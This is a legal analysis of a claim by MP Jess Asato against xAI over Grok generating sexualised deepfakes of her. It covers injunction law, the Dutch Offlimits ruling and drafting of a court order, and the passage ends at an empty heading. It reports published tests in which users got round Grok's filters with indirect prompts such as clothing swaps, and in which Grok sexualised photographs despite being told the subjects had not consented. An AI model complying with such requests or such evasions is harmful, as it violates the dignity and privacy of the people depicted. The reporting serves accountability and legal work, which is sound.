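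Courts can grant injunctions even against companies that have done nothing wrong. In Cartier v British Telecommunications (2018), luxury brands had obtained injunctions requiring internet providers to block websites selling counterfeit goods. The Supreme Court held that the brands should pay for the blocking because the providers were innocent. By the same reasoning, Asato could perhaps seek an injunction against X without proving that X had broken the law, but she would first have to add X to the case. If xAI loses, it would presumably have to pay for its own safeguards because it would not be innocent.

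An injunction based on the privacy claim would most naturally forbid xAI to publish certain images, because misuse of private information requires a positive act. Data protection law requires precautions, so a compliance order could require xAI to install them. xAI might need the same filter under either order, because Grok makes its images automatically and the company could not obey a ban on publishing certain images without some way to block them.

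Both powers are discretionary, so Asato could prove her whole case and still not get the order. Section 37 gives the wider discretion, because a judge can consider anything relevant to what is just, whereas a compliance order under section 167 has to serve compliance with data protection law. Judges have developed detailed principles for injunctions and would probably borrow from them when deciding whether to make a compliance order.

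### Before trial and after it

Asato would have to ask for an interim injunction under section 37, because section 167 applies only once a court is satisfied that an infringement has occurred. Under American Cyanamid v Ethicon (1975), the applicant usually has to show a serious question to be tried. The judge then considers whether damages would be an adequate remedy and which side would suffer more if the interim decision proved wrong.

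Her application would probably face a stricter test. If an order might affect freedom of expression, the Human Rights Act 1998 requires the applicant to show that she is likely to succeed at trial, which usually means more likely than not. Judges are also more cautious before trial about ordering a defendant to do something than about ordering it to stop.

Asato may also have had practical reasons not to apply for an interim injunction. A claimant who obtains one normally has to promise to compensate the defendant if it turns out that the court should not have granted it, and Asato would be taking that risk over changes to a commercial AI product. She also filed her claim almost five months after the images appeared, and judges are sceptical of claimants who say a matter is urgent after waiting that long. In the Netherlands, Offlimits took the faster route and got a ruling in summary proceedings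 on 26 March, less than two months after it summoned xAI.

xAI could avoid a final order by settling or by giving the court an undertaking, a formal promise that has much the same force as an injunction. Ravi Naik, Asato's solicitor, seems to have left room for this. He told Reuters that she wanted an order bringing Grok into compliance "if xAI refuses to do so".

### Whether a judge should make the order

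When she announced the claim, Asato compared the case to a manufacturer selling a faulty car. It doesn't matter that the manufacturer later recalls the cars and fixes the fault, she said, because "once the damage is done, the damage is done", ABC News reported. This is a good argument for compensation, but it does little to support her request for the order. The order concerns future images, so she has to show that there is still a risk of them.

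The risk is clearest for existing images, because new people can find and copy them as long as they stay online. In PJS v News Group Newspapers (2016), the Supreme Court kept in place an interim injunction that stopped an English newspaper from publishing an account of a celebrity's sex life, although the account had already appeared abroad and online. The court reasoned that publication in the newspaper would be a further intrusion. The ruling supports an order to delete the remaining images, even if many people have already seen them.

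On the risk of new images, Asato can point out that users targeted her because she criticised Grok, and that suing its developer has given them another reason. Reuters also found in February that Grok was still making sexualised images without consent. xAI can cite the safeguards it has added. IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law* (2026) reports that Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, found a breach of Canadian law but said that X and xAI had acted to reduce the risk of sexualised deepfakes.

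xAI could also say that damages are enough. The High Court can award damages instead of an injunction, and under the traditional guidelines from Shelfer v City of London Electric Lighting (1895) it may do so if the harm is small, money can measure it and adequately compensate for it, and an injunction would be oppressive. In Coventry v Lawrence (2014), a case about noise from a motor racing track, the Supreme Court told judges not to apply those guidelines mechanically. Even so, they help to separate the images. Money might be an adequate remedy for one crude cartoon. It would be a poor one for another assault video, and if the court relied on damages alone, xAI could treat each payment as the price of carrying on.

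Cost is a more serious objection. In Redland Bricks v Morris (1969), a company had dug for clay so close to a market garden that the land began to slip into the pit. The House of Lords set aside an order to restore support for the land, partly because the work would have cost more than the garden was worth. But Lord Upjohn added that a defendant who had acted wantonly and quite unreasonably might have to do such work even at disproportionate expense. Asato's allegation that xAI weakened its safety filters would also help her here, since a company that removed a safeguard to attract users would have little ground to object to the cost of restoring it.

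The comparison with land is imperfect because Asato's freedom from sexual images has no market price. A judge would more likely ask whether a less drastic order would protect her, and how many lawful uses of Grok the order would prevent. Ordinary users would lose almost nothing if Grok refused to sexualise photographs of Asato, but blocking every picture that might show her could stop people making legitimate images of her and perhaps of women who look like her. An order limited to sexualised images therefore has a much better chance than the version JURIST describes.

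xAI might also argue that a regulator should supervise the design of an AI system. The ICO has technical staff and can require changes that protect everybody, whereas a judge hears one claimant's evidence and then moves on to another case. There is some sense in this, but Parliament gave individuals their own route to court in section 167. The ICO's investigation doesn't take that away, though a judge might prefer not to impose technical requirements that conflict with the regulator's.

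### Mosley v Google

The nearest English precedent for such an order is Max Mosley's claim against Google, which never reached trial. Mosley, then the head of world motor sport's governing body, won £60,000 in his 2008 case against News Group Newspapers over its secret film of him, but pictures from the film stayed online. Google removed pages from its search results when he reported them, but the same pictures kept appearing at other addresses. So he sued under the previous data protection law to make Google block the images themselves.

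Google asked the High Court to dismiss Mosley's claim without a trial, but Mr Justice Mitting refused in January 2015. Both sides accepted that Google could block individual images without disproportionate effort or expense, as it already did with images of child abuse. Google objected that EU law prohibited courts from ordering it to monitor everything it handled, but Mitting thought a trial judge might well find that it could block these pictures without such monitoring. Courts in Paris and Hamburg had already ordered Google to block specific pictures of Mosley. The two sides settled on confidential terms in May 2015, so no English judge decided whether Mosley was entitled to the order.

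A similar case in Northern Ireland, AY v Facebook (2016), also ended in a settlement. A naked photograph of a 14-year-old girl had appeared repeatedly on Facebook, and the judge refused to strike out her claim that the company should have used available technology to stop the photograph from being reposted. The two cases show that a claim for technical blocking is arguable, but Asato needs more than an arguable claim to win.

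They also concerned pictures that already existed. A company can turn a known picture into a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from its contents, and compare every new file with it. Good systems still recognise the picture after it has been resized or slightly changed. A person has already decided what the picture shows and whether it is offensive, so nobody has to decide again. Asato could ask for the same treatment of the January images, and this part of her order is close to what Mosley wanted.

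Fingerprints can't stop a picture that Grok has not made yet, because there is nothing to compare it with. For every relevant request, Grok would have to detect whether the request or a photograph concerned Asato, even if the user never typed her name, and then determine whether the order forbade the resulting picture. It would miss some pictures of Asato and block some of other people. Mitting could rely on an agreed fact about what Google's technology could do, but xAI and Asato may well disagree about what is possible with Grok.

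In another respect, her request is less demanding than Mosley's. Google had to deal with pictures that strangers put on websites it didn't run, while Grok generates every picture on xAI's own computers, where the company can check it before anyone else sees it. The EU rule that Google relied on no longer binds British courts, and it protected only companies that handled other people's material. xAI has said since January that the @grok account will not edit real people into revealing clothing. To keep that promise, it already has to judge pictures that do not exist yet, so xAI would find it difficult to argue that no court could require it to do the same for Asato.

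## Whether xAI's own restrictions make an order unnecessary

xAI could resist Asato's order by proving that Grok no longer makes the images she complains of. Published tests support part of that claim. After the middle of January the @grok account posted far fewer sexualised images of real people, but Grok's private tools went on making them for months. In March a Dutch judge considered xAI's evidence about its safeguards and was not convinced.

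xAI gave its fullest account of those safeguards in the Dutch case. According to the Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026), the company's lawyers wrote on 6 March that by 20 January at the latest it had restricted images of real people in revealing clothing everywhere in the world. They listed three places where the restriction applied: the @grok account, the private Grok tab inside X, and the chatbot on Grok.com. They did not list the standalone app. A test from before 20 January can't show that the finished safeguards failed, so the dates of the tests matter.

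### Tests of the @grok account

NBC News reviewed the account's replies, apparently on 9 January, and found that it had largely stopped making sexualised images of identifiable people. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that about half of the account's images showed people in minimal attire around New Year, and that the share had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

Most of that fall came before xAI announced on 14 January that the account would refuse such edits. The earlier limit to paying users probably explains more of it, perhaps along with unannounced filters. The fall is therefore poor evidence that the later restriction works. A low overall rate also does not help someone whom particular users target, as they did Asato around 11 January.

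By spring the @grok account was refusing or ignoring many sexualised requests. But NBC News' *Musk's Grok AI chatbot is still making sexual deepfakes*, published on 14 April, found dozens of sexualised images and videos of real people posted on X over the previous month. Grok had stopped responding to direct requests to put someone in a bikini, so users asked indirectly, for example by telling it to swap the clothes in two photographs. None of the women was naked. The @grok account posted some of the results and users posted others. xAI told the Dutch court that the account made images only for X Premium subscribers, so the people who used it to make them were presumably paying.

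After NBC asked xAI about the images, most of them disappeared from X. The company then said it continuously monitors public use, studies attempts at evasion and often updates its models. NBC's reporters found the examples using X's ordinary search, so there were probably more. Their method could not show how many requests Grok refused for each one it accepted.

### Tests of the website, the app and the Grok tab

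In the same January review, NBC found that the Grok tab on X and the standalone app still produced images of people in swimwear and underwear without their consent. Neither required a paid account, so someone could have made the pictures of Asato two days later without a subscription and posted them on X.

The Guardian reported on 16 January that it had used photographs of fully clothed real women to make short videos of them stripping to bikinis. It was able to post the videos on X, where anyone with an account could watch them within seconds. The reporters seem to have made the videos with the separate Grok tool and then uploaded them, so they tested that tool and X's moderation, not the @grok account. It is unclear whether they had paid for access. AI Forensics reported a few days later that Grok's website and app could produce much more explicit material than Grok did on X, including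 full nudity and sexual acts.

Reuters carried out the most systematic test, with requests made before and after 20 January. Nine reporters in Britain and the United States gave Grok clothed photographs of themselves and one another, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. They told it that the people pictured had not consented. In some requests they added that the person was vulnerable or that the aim was to humiliate them. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had said the person was especially vulnerable. On 27 and 28 January, it complied with 29 of 43 requests. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests.

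Grok's compliance rate fell from 82% to 67%, but with so few requests, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. Reuters could not tell whether xAI had changed anything. The second batch is more damaging for xAI because it came a week after the date by which xAI says its safeguards applied worldwide. xAI could answer that the reporters used the app, which was not on its list, but it would then be admitting that the app still lacked the safeguards. Reuters distinguished the chatbot from the public @grok account but did not specify which version the reporters used or whether they had paid.

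The reporters had agreed to the use of their photographs, but that hardly weakens the test, because they told Grok they had not. A better objection is that six of the nine reporters were men. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* (2026) suggests that xAI's filters may have protected women better. Reuters did not publish separate figures for men and women, but in one case Grok put a woman in a bikini after a reporter said she was a friend's sister who had not given permission.

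The most recent review, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (June 2026), examined hundreds of public Grok.com links to images and videos that users had made with Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video generator. It found dozens that were sexualised, some photorealistic and others animated. They depicted celebrities and at least one politician whom a giant man was holding against their will, which is uncomfortably close to the video of Asato. xAI removed the links after WIRED found them, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

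WIRED examined finished images and did not report what kind of account had made them. Users may have created some before xAI tightened its filters. The review shows that xAI was still hosting such material in June, but it is weaker evidence that Grok would still generate it. Nobody has reported a comparable test since, so the public evidence is about six months old, and xAI may have improved Grok in the meantime.

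### The Dutch case against xAI and X

A judge in Amsterdam had to decide whether xAI's safeguards were good enough. The foundation Offlimits sued three companies: X.AI LLC, X Corp., which runs X outside Europe, and X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), an Irish company that runs it in the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom. Offlimits had concluded that regulators were moving too slowly, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (2026). On 4 February it demanded that the companies stop Grok from undressing real people without their consent and from making sexual images of children. It got no reply at first and served its summonses on 24 February.

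The companies told the court they shared these aims, so the main factual dispute was whether they had done enough. In the letter of 6 March, their lawyers had written that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok could still make either kind of image. When the two sides met on 9 March, Offlimits said its own tests had produced such images. The lawyers asked for the accounts, tools, exact prompts, dates and results so that their clients could close any gap.

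Later that day Offlimits tested Grok again. It used a photograph of a real man to get Grok to make a video of him undressing, and Grok did not check whether he had consented. On 11 March, the day before the hearing, Offlimits sent the companies examples of what it had made and wrote that illegal images were still easy to produce with both free and paid Grok accounts.

xAI replied that it had repeated Offlimits' prompts and that the Grok tab on X had refused them. It also argued that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that xAI said it should not be penalised for what malicious users did.

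The judge, E. A. Messer, ruled against the companies on 26 March, finding that xAI could not maintain both that Grok was unable to make child abuse images and that complete prevention was impossible. The judge also saw no reason why the January measures should cover the Grok tab and the website but apparently not the app. xAI's own test did not remove the doubt, because it left out prompts that mentioned a child's age. xAI could not legally try those prompts, but it did not have to claim, as it had, that no prompt could produce child abuse images.

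xAI's repeat of the prompts was weak evidence for another reason. An image generator can refuse a request once and accept it the next time, and xAI already had Offlimits' examples, so it could have blocked those particular requests. There is no evidence that it did.

Offlimits did not have to show that Grok made such images often, because one video of a real person was enough to cast doubt on the lawyers' categorical denial. It had also submitted sexualised images of an invented girl who it said looked about 14, but the judge did not decide whether they were illegal. The judge stressed that Offlimits had made the video on the same day as the denial. The court's own account of the facts dates the denial three days earlier, but this error makes little difference to the reasoning.

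### An order without a finding of liability

xAI made much the same argument in Amsterdam as it now makes in London: the user generates the image and Grok is only a tool. The Amsterdam District Court did not need to decide whether that was right. The judge reasoned that images undressing people without their consent break data protection law, and that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent them. A company can deny that it is liable for such images and still have to stop them. The judge could therefore impose the ban whether or not xAI was liable alongside its users.

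This makes sense because compensating a victim and preventing new images are different problems. The user who requested an existing image may be to blame for it and owe the victim money. But nobody can sue the next user before knowing who it will be, while xAI can change Grok before that user makes a request.

The judge's reasoning is brief, and part of it could help xAI. The judge called the company an "internet intermediary", a term that usually describes businesses that carry or host other people's material, and xAI could quote this to support its claim that users are the real makers of the images. But the judge also thought it plausible that the companies were unlawfully and culpably contributing to a climate of online abuse. Golunova (2026), in *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*, interprets the ruling to mean that they did so by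 failing to install sufficient safeguards.

Another passage may be more useful to Asato. The court noted, when deciding that it had jurisdiction, that xAI's privacy policy names the company as the controller of personal data about people living in the Netherlands. xAI also did not dispute that Grok had processed the data of the man in the test video. If xAI's policy for Britain has similar wording, the company would find it awkward to argue that only the users were controllers. It could reply that a privacy policy covers a company's customers, not strangers in photographs they upload.

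Asato can't simply adopt the judge's approach to liability, because section 167 requires an infringement. The general power that English judges used in Cartier doesn't require one, but no English court is known to have used that power in this way against the developer of an AI model.

### What the judge ordered

The ban prohibits xAI from generating or distributing sexual images of people living in the Netherlands with any function that wholly or partly undresses them without their explicit consent. A second ban covers sexual images of children in the Netherlands. xAI must also confirm to Offlimits in writing that it has complied, and explain how.

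X Corp. and XIUC may offer Grok on X only while it complies with the ban. The judge included the two companies because users can move easily between Grok and X, and because neither company had shown that the controls on sharing these images on X were stricter than the controls on creating them with Grok. For X Corp., the condition applies only to images of real people living in the Netherlands, because the court had no jurisdiction over pictures of fictional people that circulate abroad. Both companies must also confirm their compliance in writing.

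Each of the three companies has to pay Offlimits €100,000 for every day or part of a day on which it disobeys, up to €10 million per company and €30 million in total. A company would reach its limit after 100 days. If xAI had been in breach from the day of the judgment and the penalty had started at once, it would have reached that limit in early July, but the ban would have continued.

The judge reasoned that the companies would pay nothing if such images were impossible, as they claimed. That is a fair answer to the letter of 6 March, but it does not answer xAI's argument that no filter is perfect. The ban makes no exception for a company that has taken every reasonable precaution. Read literally, it sets the same penalty for a day with one forbidden image as for a day with thousands.

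The order also contains two numbering mistakes. The paragraph that requires X Corp. to confirm its compliance refers to xAI's penalty instead of the ban on X Corp., and the equivalent paragraph for XIUC refers to a duty of X Corp. The intention is clear enough, but companies facing penalties this large have an incentive to exploit careless drafting.

The judge capped the penalties, narrowed the claim against X Corp. and limited the ban on digitally undressing people to those who live in the Netherlands. Offlimits was therefore not quite right to announce that the court had granted all its claims and that the ruling "applies worldwide". But it has a good practical argument for worldwide effect, because xAI cannot tell from a photograph where the person lives and can reliably protect Dutch residents only by refusing such edits of everyone. An order protecting only Asato would not put the same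 pressure on xAI.

### After the judgment

There are no reports that the companies appealed, that they sent the written confirmations, or that Offlimits has claimed a penalty. The confirmations would have gone to Offlimits, so the companies may have sent them without anyone else knowing. Offlimits would have a strong reason to claim the money if it had clear proof of a breach, so the lack of a reported claim is a modest sign that Grok improved. But it may only mean that Offlimits could not prove that somebody in a new image lived in the Netherlands.

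In one of NBC's examples, Grok made a sexualised video of an actor on 6 April, eleven days after the Dutch ruling. WIRED found its images in June. Both reports suggest that Grok's safeguards were still incomplete, but neither shows that xAI broke the Dutch order, because nothing indicates that the people shown lived in the Netherlands.

The European Commission began investigating X over Grok in January and had not reached a decision by 3 December, according to Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports so far had assessed Grok as a risk, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". X made those assessments, not xAI, but they are another reason for a court to want evidence from outside Musk's companies.

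An EU ban on AI nudification tools also took effect in the first week of December. The ban does not apply in Britain, but if xAI strengthens Grok's filters to comply, the company may find it easier to use the same filters everywhere. It could then cite them in London to argue that an order is unnecessary.

### How far the ruling helps Asato

The evidence from Amsterdam is more useful in London than Dutch law is, because it concerns the same company and model, and xAI offered similar excuses. Asato can use the letter of 6 March to argue that a judge should not accept xAI's assurances without proof. She can also treat the letter's statement about 100% compliance as an admission that some risk remains. But xAI can use the same statement to argue that an order forbidding every possible failure would demand something no company can deliver.

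The Dutch ruling does not bind an English judge. It came from summary proceedings, in which a judge decides provisionally what seems plausible, without a trial's full examination of the evidence. Offlimits won by raising reasonable doubts about xAI's safeguards that xAI failed to remove. At trial in London, Asato will have to prove disputed facts on the balance of probabilities, and such doubts may not be enough to show a real risk of future images. But she should get access to xAI's internal test results, which would tell her much more than Offlimits could learn from outside.

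Offlimits also brought its case on behalf of potential victims throughout the Netherlands, so a successful test on one man's photograph could help all of them. Asato wants protection for herself, so xAI could answer her by proving that Grok refuses to make sexualised images of her on X, the website and the app. There is no report that it has tried to prove this. If it has blocked such images, it could offer the court an undertaking to keep blocking them.

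English courts enforce injunctions by punishing contempt, whereas the Dutch order sets a daily penalty in advance. The Dutch ban is also narrower than the order Asato seeks. It would probably cover the bikini pictures and perhaps the assault video, but it offers little support for a ban on all manipulated images.

Even if Grok passes every test by the time of the trial, Asato can argue that xAI is free to remove safeguards it adopted voluntarily. She alleges that xAI has weakened its filters before. NBC reported that in October 2025 Musk responded to an AI video of a sexualised robot by complaining that competitors "do better deep fakes" and saying that his company would have to "step up our game". He may have been joking, but a judge could reasonably want something more binding than xAI's present policy.

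## How the order could be worded

Disobeying a court order of this kind is contempt, so an English judge has to tell xAI precisely what it must do. In Redland Bricks v Morris, the clay-pit case, Lord Upjohn said a defendant must know "exactly in fact what he has to do" so that he can give his contractors the right instructions, according to the case summary *Morris v Redland Bricks Ltd*. The House of Lords set aside the order in that case both because of the cost of the works and because the order did not specify them. ICLR, which publishes law reports, puts the works at £35,000 and the land at £1,600.

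### Ordering a result or a continuing activity

Co-operative Insurance v Argyll Stores (1998) shows why precise wording matters. Argyll closed a loss-making Safeway supermarket in Sheffield in 1995, although its lease required it to keep the shop open until 2014. The Court of Appeal ordered it to keep trading, but the House of Lords overturned that order. Estates Gazette's *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd* sets out the Lords' decision in full.

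Lord Hoffmann distinguished orders to achieve a result from orders to carry on an activity. A judge can decide whether a builder has obeyed an order to finish a house by looking at the finished house. But if a court orders a company to run a shop, the landlord can complain repeatedly that the company is running it badly, and each complaint may need another expensive hearing, with the threat of punishment behind it. The Safeway lease made this worse because it only required the shop to stay "open for retail trade", without specifying how much trade or in how much of the building.

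The order Asato seeks contains both kinds of duty. Deleting the January images from xAI's servers is a result that the company can achieve once and prove. Preventing new images is more like running the shop, because Grok receives new requests every day and xAI keeps replacing its models. Each new image that got through could lead to another hearing.

But the supermarket case is less of an obstacle for Asato than it looks. Lord Hoffmann stressed that both companies had purely financial interests, so damages could end their dispute, whereas money would not protect Asato from further videos. Her order also would not force xAI to run a business at a loss, since xAI could comply by refusing to make any pictures of her. Lord Hoffmann also accepted that courts tolerate some imprecision when they order a defendant to achieve a result and the claimant has a strong case.

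### "Effective and permanent technical measures"

The words JURIST quotes from Asato's request would probably fail Lord Upjohn's test if they stood alone. "Technical measures" does not identify any measure. "Effective" sets no standard. Most engineers would call a filter effective if it stopped 999 attempts out of 1,000, but the remaining attempt would still produce an image of Asato. The only sensible reading of "permanent" is that xAI must keep protecting her with whatever filter suits the current model, but the word could also mean that xAI must keep the same filter for ever.

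Section 167 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* creates a further difficulty, because it lets a judge require "steps specified in the order". Asato's phrase describes what the steps should achieve and leaves xAI to work them out. Her particulars may contain more detail than the press has quoted. She could also use the judge's power under the same section to order a company to refrain from specified steps. "Do not generate sexualised images of Jess Asato" fits that power fairly well, but it is an absolute ban, and xAI says no company can guarantee perfect compliance.

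Asato can reasonably reply that only xAI knows how Grok works, so her lawyers would be guessing if they listed the steps it must take. They might choose a measure that is expensive and useless, or one that the next model makes obsolete. An order to achieve a result would let xAI choose the cheapest method that works. Its own engineers would do the work, and they need less instruction than a brick company's contractors.

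This is persuasive as a matter of fairness, but it does not change the words of section 167. As a practical answer, the judge could ask xAI to propose the steps, which would make it hard for xAI to complain later that it did not understand them. Asato's experts could then criticise the proposal, using the documents that xAI discloses before trial, and the judge could write the final list into the order.

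Asato should not rely on a vague order to frighten xAI into doing more than the law requires. Lord Hoffmann thought judges should avoid orders "which work only if no one inquires too closely into what they mean".

### Two models from orders against internet companies

In *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland Limited* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide how far an order can reach beyond the exact material a court has found unlawful. Glawischnig-Piesczek was an Austrian Green politician. A Facebook user had shared an article about her party's refugee policy, with her photograph, and added a comment that the Austrian courts found defamatory. Facebook did not remove the comment when she asked. A Vienna court then banned the company from publishing her photograph alongside the same allegations or others of equivalent meaning.

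EU law did not allow a court to impose a general duty on Facebook to monitor its users, but the CJEU held that it did allow a ban on content equivalent to what the court had found unlawful. Without such a ban, a user could change a few words and the claimant would have to sue again. The order must identify specific elements, such as the person's name and the content the court found unlawful. Any differences between the old and new versions must also be small enough for the company to rely on automated tools without having to make "an independent assessment".

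The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that Facebook and digital rights activists called equivalent content "a vague concept" that could seriously restrict free expression. Stanford CIS (2019), an American centre for internet law, wrote that the ruling seems to prevent courts from requiring employees to review the filters' results. Such review matters for pictures, because a person may see at once that a filter has made a mistake.

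The CJEU's approach would work well for the January images. The judge could attach the assault video to the order and ban any version that shows essentially the same scene. The approach would work less well for new images, because a bikini picture and an assault video have no message in common. To cover new images, the order would need a general category, and somebody would have to judge whether each picture belongs to it. An English judge, who is no longer bound by the EU rule against general monitoring, could require human review of doubtful cases.

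The second model is Cartier, a case about websites that sold counterfeit luxury goods. The UK Supreme Court's summary, *Cartier International AG and others (Respondents) v British Telecommunications Plc and another* (2018), describes an order requiring five internet providers to "block or attempt to block" named websites and other addresses that gave access to them. The word "attempt" is useful to Asato's lawyers because it allows for the possibility that blocking may fail.

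The Supreme Court made the brands pay for the blocking and rejected the argument that the providers should contribute because they profit from internet traffic. It added that different considerations might apply to companies that host material, because they are more involved in the wrong.

xAI is more involved than a host, so it would have difficulty passing on the cost of its filter. The question would become awkward only if a judge found no infringement but still made an order under the general power to grant injunctions. xAI could then ask Asato to pay, and changing an AI model might cost far more than blocking a website. A finding that xAI broke the law would therefore help her even if the damages were small.

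### Whose image

The simplest order would cover requests that contain Asato's name, but users could easily evade it by uploading her photograph without naming her or by asking for "the MP for Lowestoft". An order that covered her face would apply to uploaded photographs, but xAI would need reference pictures to recognise her, and Asato would have to agree to that use of her data.

Lookalikes are harder to deal with in the wording. If the order covered every picture that resembled Asato, xAI could break it when a user asked for an imaginary woman who happened to have similar features, even though nobody had targeted Asato and the company could not have foreseen the resemblance. A fairer order would apply only if the user supplied her name, her photograph or a description that identified her, and the result was recognisably her.

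### Which content, and whether a bikini counts

"Manipulated", the broadest word in the reports of Asato's request, covers too much. A newspaper that used Grok to brighten a photograph of her would be manipulating it. "Sexualised" is closer to her complaint, but people would disagree about which borderline images it covers. For example, some of the January pictures exaggerated her breasts, and it is unclear whether the same change to a picture of her fully clothed would count.

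The criminal law has a more exact definition. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) applies to an image that looks like a photograph or film of an adult and appears to show that person in an "intimate state". Section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, added by the *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023), defines that phrase. It covers sexual acts, other things a reasonable person would consider sexual, use of the toilet, and exposed genitals, buttocks or breasts. These body parts also count as exposed if only underwear covers them or if they are visible through wet or transparent clothing.

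Although a bikini is not underwear, it may leave part of the breasts or buttocks bare, and the definition includes "all or part" of them. But Section 66D excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", apart from breastfeeding. Women in bikinis are ordinarily seen on beaches, so a plain bikini picture of Asato probably falls outside the definition. The New Statesman (2026) took the same view of Grok's bikini images, but said they could qualify where the prompts produced a clearly sexual scene. An image of her in a transparent bikini should also qualify.

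The statutory definition may also miss part of the assault video. If the men lift Asato's skirt and the viewer sees her underwear, the definition probably covers that moment. It probably would not cover a version that ended when they chloroformed her, although that version would be almost as frightening.

Asato therefore needs a wider definition than the criminal one, and she could take some of the wording from X. In January, X announced limits on images of "real people in bikinis, underwear and similar attire", according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. "Similar attire" is a little vague, and xAI might ask whether it includes a leotard. But xAI would struggle to argue that nobody could follow a rule that X, its own network, had announced publicly. A sensible order could combine the criminal definition, X's wording on clothing, and a separate ban on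 scenes of sexual assault. It would leave out the swastika pictures, which may be offensive but raise different questions.

### Consent, news and satire

The test in the 2025 Act is whether the person who made an image reasonably believed that its subject consented. A court can apply this test because it can hear evidence about what the person knew. The test would work badly for Grok, because a user could type that Asato had agreed and Grok would again treat the request as well-intentioned. The order should therefore recognise only written consent that she or her solicitors give to xAI.

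The Act also provides a defence of "reasonable excuse", which a journalist or satirist might rely on. The government has two years to review how the defence works. If the order included the same defence, xAI's software would have to determine whether each user had a reasonable excuse, which it probably can't do reliably. Defining the image more narrowly would avoid most of this problem, because a reporter can write about the case without asking Grok for another bikini picture, and a cartoonist could still draw Asato with a hammer and sickle.

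The order would still block some political jokes. In January Musk posted an image of Keir Starmer, then prime minister, in a bikini, according to Crowell & Moring's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools as scrutiny of Grok*. The order would forbid a similar realistic picture of Asato, even one meant as satire. This loss is real but small, because the satirist could make the same point with an obvious drawing or by showing her in other clothes.

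The Act has one exception worth copying, under which altering a photograph is not an offence if the new version shows nothing intimate that the original did not. With a similar exception in the order, a newspaper could use Grok to crop a genuine photograph of Asato on a beach.

### Products, time and territory

The order should cover every image and video system that xAI operates, whatever the company calls it. An order that named only the @grok account would leave out the app and the website, and one that named a particular model could be outdated within months if xAI replaced that model. The order should be limited to systems that xAI operates because the company cannot control a model after somebody has downloaded it. If SpaceX moved Grok to another subsidiary, the order might not follow it automatically, so Asato should ask for an undertaking that xAI will not transfer the system unless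 the new operator accepts the same duties.

The ban on new images could last for Asato's lifetime, since data protection law covers only living people. Any technical steps named in the order should apply for a shorter time. A judge could require xAI to review them every year, or whenever it launches a new image model.

The order's territorial scope is more contentious. The CJEU held that EU law does not prevent an order from having worldwide effect if it respects international law. Dutch courts have often taken a narrower approach. Offlimits' *Summons in Summary Proceedings* (2026) cites orders to make gambling services and file-sharing links unavailable to people in the Netherlands.

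If an English order covered only British users, somebody in France could still make a picture of Asato and post it on X, where her constituents would see it. A worldwide ban would prevent this, but xAI could object that an English judge was deciding what Americans may create. Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order against Google in 2017, and a court in California then blocked its enforcement in the United States. Asato's best argument is that her order would protect one person in Britain and cover a narrow class of pictures. If the judge still hesitated to impose a worldwide ban, the order could instead forbid xAI from making the images for users in Britain or letting anyone in Britain see them.

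### Three sample clauses

The following clauses are illustrations and do not come from the court documents. All three use this definition:

> "Sexualised image" means a realistic image or video, generated from the Claimant's name, her photograph or a description that identifies her, that recognisably shows her (a) in an intimate state, as defined in section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act 2003, (b) in a bikini, underwear or similar clothing, or (c) as the victim of a sexual assault. It excludes an image for which she has given xAI written consent, and an edited genuine photograph if the edit adds nothing described in (a) to (c).

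The first clause is an absolute ban on a result:

> xAI must not generate or publish a sexualised image of the Claimant with any system it operates.

The second lists steps:

> Within 28 days xAI must, in every image and video system it operates, (a) refuse any request for a sexualised image if the request contains the Claimant's name; (b) compare every photograph a user supplies with the reference photographs in the Schedule, and refuse to sexualise any that match; and (c) compare every finished image with the same reference photographs before any user can see it, and withhold any sexualised image that matches.

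The third requires reasonable efforts towards a result:

> xAI must take all reasonable steps to prevent any system it operates from generating or publishing a sexualised image of the Claimant. Every three months it must report to her solicitors on those steps and on each failure it knows of. When xAI learns of such an image, it must remove the image within 24 hours and correct the cause within 14 days. A single image is not a breach if xAI has met these duties. Either party may ask the court to change the required steps.

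The absolute ban is the easiest to read, and it makes xAI responsible for finding a solution. But xAI would have to promise something it says is impossible. The list of steps fits section 167 best and specifies exactly what the engineers must build, but the steps may stop working even while xAI continues to follow them.

Parliament has already used the phrase "all reasonable steps" for AI developers, though it sounds vague. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, somebody accused of making or supplying an intimate image generator has a defence if they "took all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without consent. Because that offence can lead to prison, xAI would have some difficulty arguing that the phrase is too vague for a civil order. The comparison isn't exact, because the accused has to prove that defence, whereas Asato would have to prove that xAI had disobeyed the order. The reports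 would give her some of that evidence.

English judges have occasionally ordered a party to try to do something. In Peninsular Maritime v Padseal, a judge ordered landlords to use their "best endeavours" until the trial to get a lift working. Estates Gazette reports that this was described as an "unusual order", and it was only temporary, so the case gives modest support for a permanent order about software.

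The permission to return to court needs careful wording too. In the supermarket case, Lord Hoffmann knew of no final order of this kind that an English court had later changed, except where a statute had made the forbidden activity legal. He also doubted that difficulties everyone could foresee would count as a change of circumstances. Everyone can foresee that xAI will replace its models, so the order should expressly allow the court to revise the technical steps.

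### One failure under each clause

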